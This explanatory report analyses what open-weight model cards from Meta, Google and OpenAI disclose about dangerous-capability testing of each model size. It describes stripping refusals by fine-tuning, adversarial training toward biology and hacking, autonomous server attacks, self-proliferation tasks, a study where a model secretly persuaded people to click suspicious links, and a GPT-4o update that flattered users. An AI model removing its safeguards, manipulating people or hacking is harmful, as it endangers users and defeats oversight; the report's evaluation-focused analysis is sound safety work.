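# What open model cards disclose about dangerous-capability testing of each model size

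## What is a model card, and what can it say about dangerous capabilities?

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with an AI model to describe its training, performance, testing and limits. For highly capable models, the card or a longer accompanying technical report may also cover tests of whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems, or could act on its own in harmful ways. Outsiders usually have little other evidence of what the developer checked before release.

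Readers depend on the model card most when the developer releases the model for download, because the developer cannot take the model back. Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss, Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi are all released this way. Each is a family of models in several sizes, which the developer often describes in a single document. A test result in such a document may apply to every size or to only one.

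### Open weights and model sizes

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that a developer adjusts during training and that the model uses to turn an input into an output. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters are publicly available for download. Most open-weight releases leave out the training data and pipeline, so "open source" is usually the wrong name for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) places open weights on a scale of access. The scale runs from models that nobody outside the company can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces that keep the model on the company's machines, to models whose weights, data and code are all published.

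Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses control of them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way. People were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face, and even if a hosting site deletes its own copy, the copies on other people's computers keep working. A developer who wants to act on a dangerous finding therefore has to make the finding before release. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI had vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 before its 2026 release and published the weights only after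 the safety evaluations were complete.

Developers release several sizes because their users own different hardware. Google's *Model Page* (2024) for Gemma 2 says the models' small size lets people run them on a laptop or desktop. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model fits on a single data-centre chip with 80GB of memory, while the smaller one runs on systems with as little as 16GB. Small models also take less computing time to train. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours, and gpt-oss-20b took almost ten times fewer.

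The number in a model's name is normally its parameter count in billions, but some models need two counts to describe their size. Both gpt-oss models are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer holds many parallel sub-networks called experts. A small component called a router scores the experts for each token (a word or a piece of one), and only the four with the highest scores process it. The 20b model has 32 experts per layer and 20.9 billion parameters in total, of which 3.6 billion are "active", meaning they are used to process any one token. The 120b model has 128 experts per layer and 116.8 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active. The total largely determines how much memory a user needs, since every expert must be available, and the active count largely determines how much computation each token takes. The larger model has 5.6 times as many total parameters as the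 smaller one but only 1.4 times as many active parameters, so anyone who argues that a model is safer because it is smaller should say which count they mean.

### Where developers publish safety results

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card as a one- or two-page record of a model's intended uses and how well it performs for different groups of people. Its examples were a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector, and none of its suggested sections is on dangerous capabilities. The format spread widely through Hugging Face, where Liang and colleagues analysed 32,000 cards for *What's documented in AI?* (2024). According to the summary of their findings in *MetaGAI* (2026), the cards varied a good deal in quality, and the sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete.

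Developers began covering dangerous capabilities in these documents later. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, has a section on dangerous capabilities, defined as those that could enable large-scale harm. The section lists the model sizes Google put through each test. A later comparison, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), uses "model card" and "system card" for a developer's public account of its safety testing.

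That account may appear in four places: the model card, a technical report, a separate research paper or the launch post. The card, on the download page, is the shortest. For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, this is Google's *Gemma 2 model card*, which covers the whole generation. A technical report has more room for methods and scores, and Google's page links to one, along with a separate research paper, for details of its dangerous-capability tests. OpenAI also described its most demanding gpt-oss tests in a separate safety paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), opens with performance and cost.

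Developers use these labels loosely. OpenAI's gpt-oss "model card" is as long as many technical reports, and OpenAI chose that name over "system card" because other people will build the systems that use the models. The figures can also differ between places. Wallace and colleagues warn that their figures for gpt-oss-120b are not exactly comparable with the card's, because they tested a near-final version and the card reports on the release version. A result missing from the download page may still be in the technical report, so its absence means little until someone has checked all four places.

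### Refusal tests and dangerous-capability evaluations

Developers report two kinds of safety test that are easy to confuse. In a refusal test, the tester sends the model harmful requests and counts how often it complies. Some requests include a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the model's safety training. OpenAI ran tests of this kind on both gpt-oss sizes. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests what help the model could give if it did not refuse. If the model refuses the questions, the tester has to get past the refusals for the score to show what the model can do.

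A model that refuses to answer a dangerous-capability test can look as if it lacks the knowledge. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b one of OpenAI's biology tests, a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, and the model scored 0.0 because it refused to answer. They then trained it further, adding biology material and rewarding answers to unsafe requests, and it scored above the human expert baseline.

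Refusals are a real barrier in a closed model, because the company controls the only copy and can watch for people who try to get round them, but users of an open-weight model can remove them. Wallace and colleagues brought refusals of unsafe prompts close to 0% with a round of extra training that left general ability intact. Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive such training, but Casper and colleagues estimate that the best of them withstand only several hundred training steps when outside teams attack them. Even if a safeguard lasted for thousands of steps, an attacker might need only minutes of work and tens of dollars to remove it.

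Refusals still do some good after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove safeguards, and for them the model behaves as the developer intended. But Tse and colleagues point out that one competent team can remove the safeguards and upload the altered model, which others can then use without any skill of their own. They recommend judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could get out of it through fine-tuning (further training on chosen material). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for worst-case assessments to cover malicious fine-tuning, but adds that nobody yet knows how to make such estimates rigorous.

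Wallace and colleagues wrote that developers of recent open-weight models had estimated possible harm from refusal rates, and that a key flaw of this approach is that it covers only the version the developer released. Their description of the testing is too broad, since Google also lists hacking and self-proliferation tests for Gemma 2. But their objection also applies to those tests if Google ran them only on the model as released.

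Three domains recur in these evaluations. CBRN evaluations cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cyber evaluations cover attacks on computer systems. Autonomy evaluations test whether a model can carry out long tasks alone, such as copying itself to other machines, acquiring resources or doing AI research. Companies draw the boundaries differently. OpenAI tracks "AI self-improvement" and Google tests "self-proliferation", both of which fall under autonomy. Google also tests persuasion, which is outside all three domains.

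### Kinds of evidence, from weaker to stronger

Multiple-choice questions are easy to run and score, but they show only that a model can pick the right answer from a list. If the questions are public, they may also have been in the model's training data. OpenAI rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions about faulty laboratory procedures as open-ended questions, which made them harder and more realistic, and had 19 scientists with PhDs answer them to provide a baseline. To avoid using questions the model might have been trained on, it also commissioned a second set based on procedures that scientists had used in their own labs and that were not available online. Even a good score on questions like these doesn't show whether the model could guide a beginner through the physical work.

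Automated tasks come closer, because the model has to do something. In a capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), the model gets a computer with standard hacking tools and must retrieve a hidden string from a target system. OpenAI ran each of its challenges 16 times and reported pass@12, the chance that at least one of twelve attempts succeeds. In its longer "cyber range" exercises, the model must plan an attack on an emulated network and chain several exploits together. Autonomy evaluations use the same approach, with tasks such as reproducing a published AI research paper from scratch.

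Wallace and colleagues argue that a poor score on these tasks strongly suggests that a model lacks skills an autonomous attacker would need, while a good score does not prove it dangerous. A poor score supports that conclusion only if the testers tried hard to get the model to succeed. This effort, called elicitation, covers prompts, tools, repeated attempts and extra training. OpenAI cautions that its hacking scores are probably lower bounds, since better elicitation could raise them substantially.

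An uplift study measures how much a model helps people do a task. One group attempts the task with the model and another without it, and the uplift is the difference in their results. This is close to what companies say they worry about. OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological capability, for example, is meaningful uplift to novices who want to create known biological threats. But uplift studies are slow, and for weapons, researchers have to substitute a harmless task for the real one. Not every study with human participants measures uplift. For *Gemini*, Google tested whether the models could persuade or deceive people in conversation.

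Before any of these tests, the tester can apply adversarial fine-tuning, which means training the model the way an attacker might. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a seven-figure dollar computing budget, and trained gpt-oss-120b both to stop refusing and to get better at biology or hacking. For open weights, this step adds the most because it comes nearest to the model that a determined attacker would end up with. It does not improve the test that follows, so a multiple-choice test of a fine-tuned model still measures only how well it answers multiple-choice questions. An uplift study on an unmodified model, meanwhile, can miss what fine-tuning would have added.

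Of the ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 that Casper and colleagues surveyed, gpt-oss was the only one whose developer reported tests after tampering. Published accounts of chemical and biological evaluations also often give outsiders too little information to judge a test's quality. To address this, McCaslin and colleagues drew up *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting these evaluations.

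### Reading a card size by size

Casper and colleagues treated each model family as a single unit, which suited a survey of safeguards but hides differences between sizes. For example, Google's page for Gemma 2 reports general ability and content safety results for each of the 2B, 9B and 27B models, but dangerous-capability results only for the 27B.

To see which sizes a developer has covered, one can take each size and each of the three domains in turn. There are five possible entries:

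- A *named result*: the developer reports a dangerous-capability result and identifies this size as the one tested.
- An *unattributed result*: the developer reports a result for "the models" without identifying a size.
- A *stated extension*: the developer gives no result for this size but states in words that another size's result covers it.
- A *silent extension*: the developer tested another size in this domain and released this one too, without explaining why the result carries over.
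- *No disclosed test*: the developer reports no dangerous-capability test in this domain for any size.

Suppose a company releases two models, Heron-3B and Heron-30B, with one model card. The company reports that Heron-30B scored below experts on a biology test, and adds that Heron-3B is less capable and so doesn't need its own test. It reports that Heron-30B solved 12 of 40 CTF challenges, but doesn't mention Heron-3B. It also reports that "the Heron models" completed none of ten self-replication tasks.

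| Domain | Heron-30B | Heron-3B |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Named result | Stated extension |
| Cyber | Named result | Silent extension |
| Autonomy | Unattributed result | Unattributed result |

The entries record what the company disclosed, not whether its reasoning about Heron-3B is sound. They also need a note on the kind of evidence, because an extension can't be stronger than the test it relies on. If the company added that both models refuse 99% of harmful requests, the table would stay the same, because a refusal rate doesn't measure capability. If it deleted the sentence about self-replication, both autonomy entries would become "no disclosed test", though the company might still have run those tests without disclosing the results.

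## Which Llama 3 sizes did Meta test, and how did it cover the others?

Meta released the Llama 3 generation in four steps during 2024. Llama 3 came out in April in two sizes, 8B and 70B. Llama 3.1 updated both sizes in July and added a 405B model. In September, Llama 3.2 added two small text models, 1B and 3B, and two models that also accept images, 11B and 90B. Llama 3.3, released in December, was a single 70B model.

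The most detailed dangerous-capability results come from the July release and are for the 405B model and, in some tests, the 70B. Meta later argued that this testing also covers the 1B and 3B. Its July documents contain no such argument for the 8B.

Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), uses "Llama 3" throughout to mean the July models, so its results do not describe the models Meta had released in April.

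### Llama 3: an uplift test without a size or a result

In the card for the April release, Meta (2024) describes two checks on CBRNE risks (CBRN plus high-yield explosives). During training, Meta repeatedly tested whether the model's responses on these subjects were safe. It also brought in outside experts for an uplift test to assess how far the model could supply expert knowledge and lower the barriers to misuse, compared with web search.

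That is a sensible comparison, but the card doesn't disclose the outcome, the number of participants, or whether "the model" was the 8B or the 70B. The entry for both sizes is therefore weaker than a result not attributed to either size, because Meta reports the test without its outcome.

For cyber risks, Meta measured how often Llama 3 suggested insecure code to programmers and how often it complied with requests to help carry out attacks. The first test measures a flaw in the model's ordinary work and the second measures refusals, so neither is a dangerous-capability evaluation. Meta says Llama 3 is "in the same range or safer than models of equivalent coding capability", again without naming a size. The card lists no autonomy test.

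### Llama 3.1: the chemical and biological study

Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, the card that all three July sizes share, is hardly more informative. It mentions uplift testing of "Llama 3.1 models" for chemical and biological weapons, a study of human hackers, and a study of autonomous attacks, but gives no sizes or results for any of them. It names a size, the 405B, only for a study of spear phishing (deceptive messages tailored to one victim). On its launch pages, Meta also wrote that it evaluated "our models" for cybersecurity and catastrophic risks. The details are in the technical report and in a separate paper on cybersecurity.

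*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the chemical and biological study. Meta recruited participants according to their scientific or operational experience and put them in teams of two, some with no formal training and others with some training and practical experience. Each team had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious biological or chemical attack, from acquiring the agent to delivering it.

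All the teams could use the internet, and all but the control teams also had Llama 3 models, which Meta had connected to web search, tools for running code and a searchable collection of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning then scored each plan at four stages of the attack, on qualities such as scientific accuracy, avoidance of detection and probability of success. To reduce bias, they used a Delphi process, in which experts revise their judgements over several rounds.

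Teams with Llama 3 did not score significantly higher than teams without it. This held for the models together, for the 70B and 405B separately, and for the chemical and biological scenarios separately. Meta concluded that releasing "Llama 3 models" carried a low risk of making chemical or biological attacks more likely.

Meta ran a preliminary study and a power analysis, which estimates how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size. But *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives neither the number of teams nor their scores, so nobody outside Meta can tell how large an uplift the study might have missed. The paper also doesn't state whether the models in the study could still refuse requests, and it describes no adversarial fine-tuning. Although Meta classes the study as CBRNE, every scenario was chemical or biological, so the study provides no evidence on radiological,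 nuclear or explosive weapons.

### Llama 3.1: the hacking study

Meta published much more detail about its other uplift study, which concerned hacking. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), which presents the third version of Meta's suite of cybersecurity tests, describes the study's design over several pages. Sixty-two Meta employees completed the study. Half were experts in offensive security, and the other half, the "novices", had technical jobs but no offensive security experience.

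Each participant spent an hour trying to take control of a practice machine using only a search engine, then an hour on a second machine using a search engine and Llama 3 405B. The researchers used an unmoderated version of the model and did not tell participants which model it was. They counted how many of four phases each person completed: scanning the network, finding a vulnerability, exploiting it and gaining full control of the machine.

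The novices completed 39 phases with the model and 32 without it, an increase of 22%. On phases they completed both with and without the model, they were an average of 9 minutes 12 seconds faster with it. Experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model. Neither difference in completion was statistically significant (p = 0.34 for novices and 0.75 for experts), and no novice completed all four phases in either hour.

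These figures are hard to interpret because the study had no separate control group and everyone used the model in the second hour. Practice from the first hour could have inflated the apparent benefit, while time pressure at the end of a session could have reduced it. The researchers varied which machine came first, which guards against one being easier than the other, but both came from the hosting service's easiest categories. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was smaller than they wanted and could reveal only large effects. The study found no large uplift on easy targets in one hour from the 405B, the only size it tested.

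### Llama 3.1: tests of the models by themselves

To test autonomous attacks, Wan and colleagues had each model target a Windows server from a Linux machine with standard hacking tools. The model wrote a command, received the output and wrote the next one, for 100 rounds. The prompt included five leaked passwords, one of which was valid on the target. The researchers ran this test 23 times with the 405B and 20 times with the 70B, and ran GPT-4 Turbo and Alibaba's Qwen2 72B for comparison.

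Both Llama models could find the services running on the server. They sometimes identified a vulnerability, but every attempt to exploit one failed. The researchers rated individual steps by risk, and no model completed a high-risk step. The 405B completed several different medium-risk steps over multiple runs, and the 70B completed at least one.

To elicit the models' capabilities, Wan and colleagues tried only three versions of the prompt. They didn't use advanced prompting methods, fine-tuning or more elaborate agent software, and they warn that an attacker who did might get better results. They cite Google's Naptime, an agent framework that raised other models' scores on an earlier version of their exploitation tests by up to 20 times.

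In the phishing test, each model tried to persuade a simulated victim to do something unsafe, such as opening a malicious attachment. Meta used "helpful-only" versions of Llama 3, which lack the usual safety training. Another language model played the victim and judged 250 conversations per model. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the 70B model succeeded in 24% of attempts and the 405B model in 14%.

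Here the smaller model, Llama 3 70B, scored higher, but copies of it also served as the simulated victim and the judge, which may have favoured it. Four human raters scored a small sample of ten cases per model, and their scores correlated strongly with the judge's (r = 0.89). This offers some reassurance about the judging, but not about whether the simulated victim behaved like a person.

Wan and colleagues also had models solve small exploitation puzzles in the style of capture-the-flag (CTF) contests. Llama 3 405B beat GPT-4 Turbo by 22% or 23% (they report both figures). They call this incremental progress, since toy programs are far simpler than real software. They tested "Llama 3 instruction tuned models" on the puzzles but discuss only the 405B's result in the text.

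A separate group of tests measures how easily someone can use the model to attack its user or operator. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. In code-interpreter abuse, a user asks the model to run code that attacks the system hosting it. These weaknesses matter to a company building a product on Llama, but a high failure rate doesn't mean the model would be better at helping someone hack other systems.

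The table combines the main figures from both documents. "Not named" means that the written account of a test does not mention that size.

| Test | 405B | 70B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Offensive ability** | | | |
| Spear phishing | 14% of attempts successful | 24% of attempts successful | Not named |
| Human-assisted hacking | No significant uplift among 62 people | Not named | Not named |
| Autonomous attack phases | No successful exploit in 23 runs | No successful exploit in 20 runs | Not named |
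| Vulnerability exploitation | 22% or 23% above GPT-4 Turbo | Unattributed | Unattributed |
| **The model's own vulnerability** | | | |
| Prompt injection | 22% of attacks succeeded | Tested, no overall rate in the text | 19% of attacks succeeded |
| Code-interpreter abuse | Complied with 1% or 10.4% of prompts | Complied with 3.8% of prompts | Not named |
| Insecure code, when asked to write a program | 38.57% of outputs | Tested, no rate in the text | Lower rate than the 405B |

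Two documents that Meta dated the same day give different rates for the 405B's code-interpreter abuse. Wan and colleagues report 1%, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 10.4%. Wan and colleagues are also inconsistent about which sizes they tested for prompt injection. Their summary names the 405B and 8B, but their method description names the 70B and 405B. Neither discrepancy affects the offensive tests, but each shows how hard it can be to tell even which size a figure belongs to.

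### How the 8B came to be covered

Wan and colleagues say their measurements supported the development of Llama 3 405B, 70B and 8B. Their written results mention the 8B only in tests of its own weaknesses, but their conclusions cover the whole family. They describe autonomous attack runs with the 405B and 70B, and judge the risk of successful autonomous attacks with "Llama 3 models" to be low.

The chemical and biological study follows the same pattern. The technical report mentions the 70B and 405B only as examples of its separate analyses, so Meta could also have tested a third model. In September, Meta clarified in the Llama 3.2 card that it had done the uplift testing for the 70B and 405B. Meta therefore relied on silent extension to cover the 8B for CBRN, and also for cyber, apart from the unattributed exploitation puzzles.

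The July documents don't use the smaller models' lower benchmark scores to explain why safety results from larger models should carry over to them. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the 8B scores 69.4 and the 405B scores 87.3. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, they score 30.4 and 50.7. An explanation was needed because Meta had used the 405B to improve the smaller models in the later stages of training. The 8B is also a popular release, with about 1.57 million downloads in a single month shown on its download page.

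### Llama 3.2: the extension in writing

Two months later, Meta did argue that its tests of larger models covered its smallest ones, the 1B and 3B. In the card for both, *Llama 3.2 1b*, Meta's discussion of CBRNE calls them "smaller and less capable derivatives of Llama 3.1". Meta then describes the uplift testing of the 70B and 405B and says it has determined that "such testing also applies to the smaller 1B and 3B models".

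Meta makes a similar but less confident claim about cyber risks. It describes the hacking and autonomous-attack studies as work on the 405B. Meta writes that because the 1B and 3B are "smaller and less capable" than that model, "we broadly believe that the testing conducted for the 405B model also applies". For weapons, it had "determined" that the results carry over. In the card, Meta neither explains the difference in wording nor reports any dangerous-capability test of either small model that might support either judgement.

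These are clear examples of a stated extension, because a reader can see which tests Meta relied on and why, and can check the premise. Meta's benchmark scores support the premise for general ability. The 1B scores 49.3 on MMLU and the 3B scores 63.4, both below the 8B and far below the 405B. General scores may not settle the matter for weapons and hacking, and the phishing result gives some reason to question whether they do.

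The 1B and 3B are "derivatives" in the sense that Meta made them partly by pruning, which removes parts of a larger network, and partly by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate the outputs of larger ones. The larger models, or teachers, were the Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Meta had used the 70B in the weapons study but had not named the 8B in any test of offensive ability. It bases its cyber conclusion about the small models on the 405B, which the card doesn't list as a teacher. That need not weaken the argument, but it means Meta is relying on the 405B being more capable than the small models, not on their being derived from it.

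Elsewhere in the same card, Meta warns that systems built on smaller models will have "a different alignment profile and safety/helpfulness tradeoff". It expects people to run the 1B and 3B models on devices such as phones, and recommends lighter safety filters for them. Meta therefore did not assume that every safety property would carry over from the larger models. This doesn't contradict the claim about capability, because the warning and recommendation concern how the models behave and what safeguards fit on a phone.

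### Llama 3.2: a different reason for the vision models

Meta released the 11B and 90B on the same day as the 1B and 3B, but the card for the two larger models gives different reasons. In *Llama 3.2 11B Vision* (2024), Meta addresses the models' new ability to understand images and does not argue from their size.

On CBRNE, Meta refers back to the uplift testing of Llama 3.1 and adds that it ran "additional targeted evaluations" of the vision models. It found that image understanding was unlikely to have increased their scientific capabilities compared with Llama 3.1. The 1B and 3B got no new testing of this kind, according to their own card. Meta gives no method or score for the vision evaluations. It also doesn't say whether it tested the 11B, the 90B or both, so the entry for each is an unattributed result.

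Meta reports no new cyber tests. It argues that the Llama 3.1 testing applies to the new models because vision capabilities are "not generally germane to cyber uplift." This is plausible as far as images are concerned, since the hacking in Meta's tests consisted of typing commands and reading text.

However, showing that images add nothing leaves a gap for the 11B. On every text benchmark in the card, the 11B and 90B score the same as the Llama 3.1 8B and 70B respectively. For instance, they score 73.0 and 86.0 on MMLU, and 51.9 and 68.0 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Matching scores would be expected if Meta added vision as its technical report describes, by attaching an image component and leaving the language model's parameters unchanged. If so, the 90B inherits the text abilities of the 70B, which Meta tested for autonomous attacks and phishing, but the 11B inherits those of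 the 8B, which Meta had treated as covered without saying so.

The following table sets out the entries for each size, from the April release to the vision models.

| Model | CBRN | Cyber | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B and 70B | Uplift test in the card, no size or result | Card reports only insecure code and compliance | None in the card |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Named result | Named result | No disclosed test |
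| Llama 3.1 70B | Named result | Named result | No disclosed test |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Silent extension | Silent extension, plus an unattributed exploitation result | No disclosed test |
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | Stated extension | Stated extension | No disclosed test |
| Llama 3.2 11B and 90B | Unattributed result | Stated extension | No disclosed test |

The named cyber results for the two largest models are of different kinds, because Meta used only the 405B in the study with human hackers. The table counts the ransomware-style attacks under cyber because the model's task was to break into a server. The model acted alone in those runs, so they could also be counted under autonomy, which would change that column. Meta's cards for all three releases list the same "critical risks": CBRNE, child safety and cyber attacks. Meta has since made loss of control one of the three risk areas in version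 2 of its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks.

### Llama 3.3, Llama 4 and Muse

The European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 3.3* lists only a 70B model for the December 2024 release, so there was no smaller size to cover. Meta's July tests concern an earlier 70B version, and their results carry over to the December model only to the extent that further training added no relevant ability.

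Llama 4 again came in several sizes, but they were harder to rank. Meta released two models, Scout and Maverick. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey, reports that Meta also previewed a substantially larger teacher model, Behemoth, which was still in training. Maverick has more total parameters than Scout but was trained for fewer chip-hours and on less data. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* lists 5.0 million chip-hours and about 40 trillion tokens for Scout, and 2.38 million chip-hours and about 22 trillion tokens for Maverick.

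In Meta's *Llama 4*, Maverick nonetheless outscores Scout by 73.4 to 69.4 on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, and by 73.7 to 70.7 on MathVista, which tests mathematical reasoning about images. "Smaller and less capable" would still describe Scout on these measures, but the gap is only three or four points, compared with 38 points between Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU. Applying Maverick's test results to Scout would therefore leave much less room for error than Meta had when it applied a larger model's results to its phone-sized models.

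In 2026 Meta began using a new name, Muse, for its open releases. SiliconANGLE reported the first in August, in *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). On October 15 Meta released a far larger model, version 1.2 of Muse Spark (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). It has 816 billion parameters in total and 42 billion active, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

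Muse Spark Open has 27 times as many total parameters as Glimmer, the other Muse model, but its active parameters are only 1.4 times Glimmer's total. Figures on size, training and general benchmarks don't show which Llama 4 or Muse models Meta tested for dangerous capabilities, so they can't support any entry for these models, even "no disclosed test".

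## Which Gemma sizes did Google test, from one generation to the next?

Google published its fullest dangerous-capability results for Gemma 2, in 2024, and has disclosed less with each generation since. The Gemma 2 results cover hacking, self-proliferation and persuasion, but only for the largest model, the 27B. For Gemma 3, in 2025, Google reported one test of weapons knowledge but did not disclose the score or which size it tested. It argued that testing a more capable model is often enough. For Gemma 4, in 2026, it reported no dangerous-capability results for any size, but wrote that the models undergo the same safety evaluations as Gemini, its family of closed models.

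Google DeepMind's Gemma Team wrote a technical report for each generation. The first, *Gemma* (2024), describes a 2B and a 7B model. The team gives no dangerous-capability result for either model in its discussion of deployment. It acknowledges that the release is irreversible and that it can't prevent people from fine-tuning Gemma for malicious purposes, and adds that Google may explore extended testing or staggered releases as capabilities advance.

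### Gemma 2: hacking tests of the 27B

Google disclosed far more about the next generation, which has 2B, 9B and 27B models. For *Gemma 2* (2024), the Gemma Team tested the 27B model on three sets of capture-the-flag (CTF) hacking challenges: the public and relatively easy InterCode-CTF, Google's own set, and a set based on the hacking-practice site Hack The Box.

The table compares the 27B with three other Google models on these challenges and on the self-proliferation tasks explained below. Gemini 1.0 Ultra was the largest of the first Gemini models, and CodeGemma 7B was a programming model from the first Gemma generation.

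| Test | Gemma 2 27B | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 1.5 Pro | CodeGemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hacking challenges solved** | | | | |
| InterCode-CTF | 34 of 76 | 28 of 76 | 62 of 76 | 12 of 76 |
| Google's own CTF challenges | 1 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 4 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Hack The Box | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| **Self-proliferation** | | | | |
| Tasks completed end to end | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Not given |
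| Tasks with every milestone passed | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | Not given |
| Milestones passed | 22 of 45 | 16 of 45 | 25 of 45 | Not given |
| Expert bits needed for all tasks | 12,462 | 13,026 | 11,046 | Not given |

The team concludes that Gemma 2 27B is much less capable at hacking than Gemini 1.5 Pro, which solved almost twice as many InterCode-CTF challenges. But the 27B solved more of them than Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google had presented as its most capable model the year before. Ultra did better than the 27B on Google's own, harder challenges. The team left out InterCode challenges that need internet access, so its InterCode scores aren't comparable with other developers' results on the same set.

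CodeGemma 7B is the only small Gemma model in the table. Because it belongs to an older generation, its scores give little idea of how Gemma 2 9B would have scored.

The team also tested whether the 27B could spot security flaws in code, using five sets of multiple-choice questions. It scored between 50% and 63% on four of them, and the team calls most of these scores close to chance. On the fifth, SecretPatch, it scored 72%, similar to Ultra's 74% and above Gemini 1.5 Pro's 67%.

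### Gemma 2: milestones and expert bits

The team tested for self-proliferation, in which a model copies itself to other machines and keeps the copies running, using ten tasks that Phuong and colleagues had published earlier in 2024. In one task, the model has to set up an open-source language model on a cloud server.

No model in the comparison completed a task from start to finish, so the pass rate alone can't show whether one is closer to success than another. The team therefore also used two finer measures. For one of them, it tested each step of a task, called a milestone, separately. A model can pass every milestone and still fail the task, because it also has to link the steps without help. Gemma 2 27B passed every milestone on one task and 22 of 45 milestones overall.

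The team also estimated expert bits, the amount of information an expert would have to supply for the model to complete each task. Picking the right one of two equally likely options takes one bit, and picking the right one of 1,024 takes ten. Gemma 2 27B needed 12,462 bits across the ten tasks, about 4% fewer than Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 13% more than Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The 27B did better than Ultra on both measures, but the team still rated the model's end-to-end ability as low because it couldn't pass even the easiest task, installing a Bitcoin wallet. The team doesn't say how many milestones, or how few bits, would have changed its decision to release the model.

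Google's model card for the Gemma 2 generation reduces all this to one line, "1/10 challenges", labelled "Self-proliferation early warning". The figure matches the number of tasks on which the 27B passed every milestone, but the model completed none of the tasks. Someone who reads only the card could easily conclude that it had completed one.

The team ran these evaluations on the instruction-tuned models, which Google had trained to follow requests and avoid harmful answers. The team describes no adversarial fine-tuning, so Wallace and colleagues' objection to testing only the released version applies.

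### Gemma 2: persuasion and weapons knowledge

Google again tested only the 27B for persuasion, which falls outside the three domains compared here. *Gemma 2* describes one study in which people chatted with what they believed was an ordinary learning assistant, while the model secretly tried to make them do something risky. It persuaded 34% to click a suspicious link and 11% to run obfuscated code in their browser. The team suspects that people trusted the chatbot partly because they were taking part in a study.

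More capable models did not always do better in that study. Gemini 1.0 Pro persuaded 43% of participants to click the link, while the larger Gemini 1.0 Ultra persuaded 18%. In Meta's phishing test of Llama 3, the 70B model also succeeded more often than the 405B.

Google disclosed much less about its weapons testing. It used an internal set of multiple-choice questions on biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and a similar knowledge test on chemical hazards. Google concluded that "Gemma models' knowledge in these domains is low", but didn't give a score, the number of questions or a standard for "low". It also didn't identify the size it tested, so this report lists the CBRN result as unattributed for all three sizes.

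In the card, Google lists CBRN among its tests for "large-scale harm" and says the results were within acceptable thresholds under its internal policies. It doesn't disclose the thresholds, and the card's table of dangerous-capability results has no row for CBRN.

### Gemma 2: the case for the 2B and 9B

The card's table covers only the 27B, so someone who plans to use the 2B will find hacking scores only for a model about ten times as large. Google implicitly extended the 27B's cyber and autonomy results to the 2B and 9B, and neither the card nor *Gemma 2* explains why they should apply.

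Google could have argued, as Meta later did for Llama 3.2, that the smaller models are less capable, though this would have been easier to argue for the 2B than for the 9B. The 2B scores 52.2 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 71.3 for the 9B and 75.2 for the 27B. The 9B is further behind the 27B in programming, scoring 40.2 against 51.8 on HumanEval, a set of short coding problems.

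Differences in training method also make parameter count a less reliable guide to ability. Google trained the 27B model from scratch but distilled the 2B and 9B models from a larger one. In an experiment with a 2B model, distillation raised the average score on three benchmarks from 60.3 to 67.7.

The missing explanation probably matters little for autonomy, because the 27B failed all ten self-proliferation tasks and it would be surprising if the 9B had completed one. It matters more for the InterCode challenges, where the 27B solved nearly half and the 9B might have solved a good share too.

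### Gemma 3: one knowledge test

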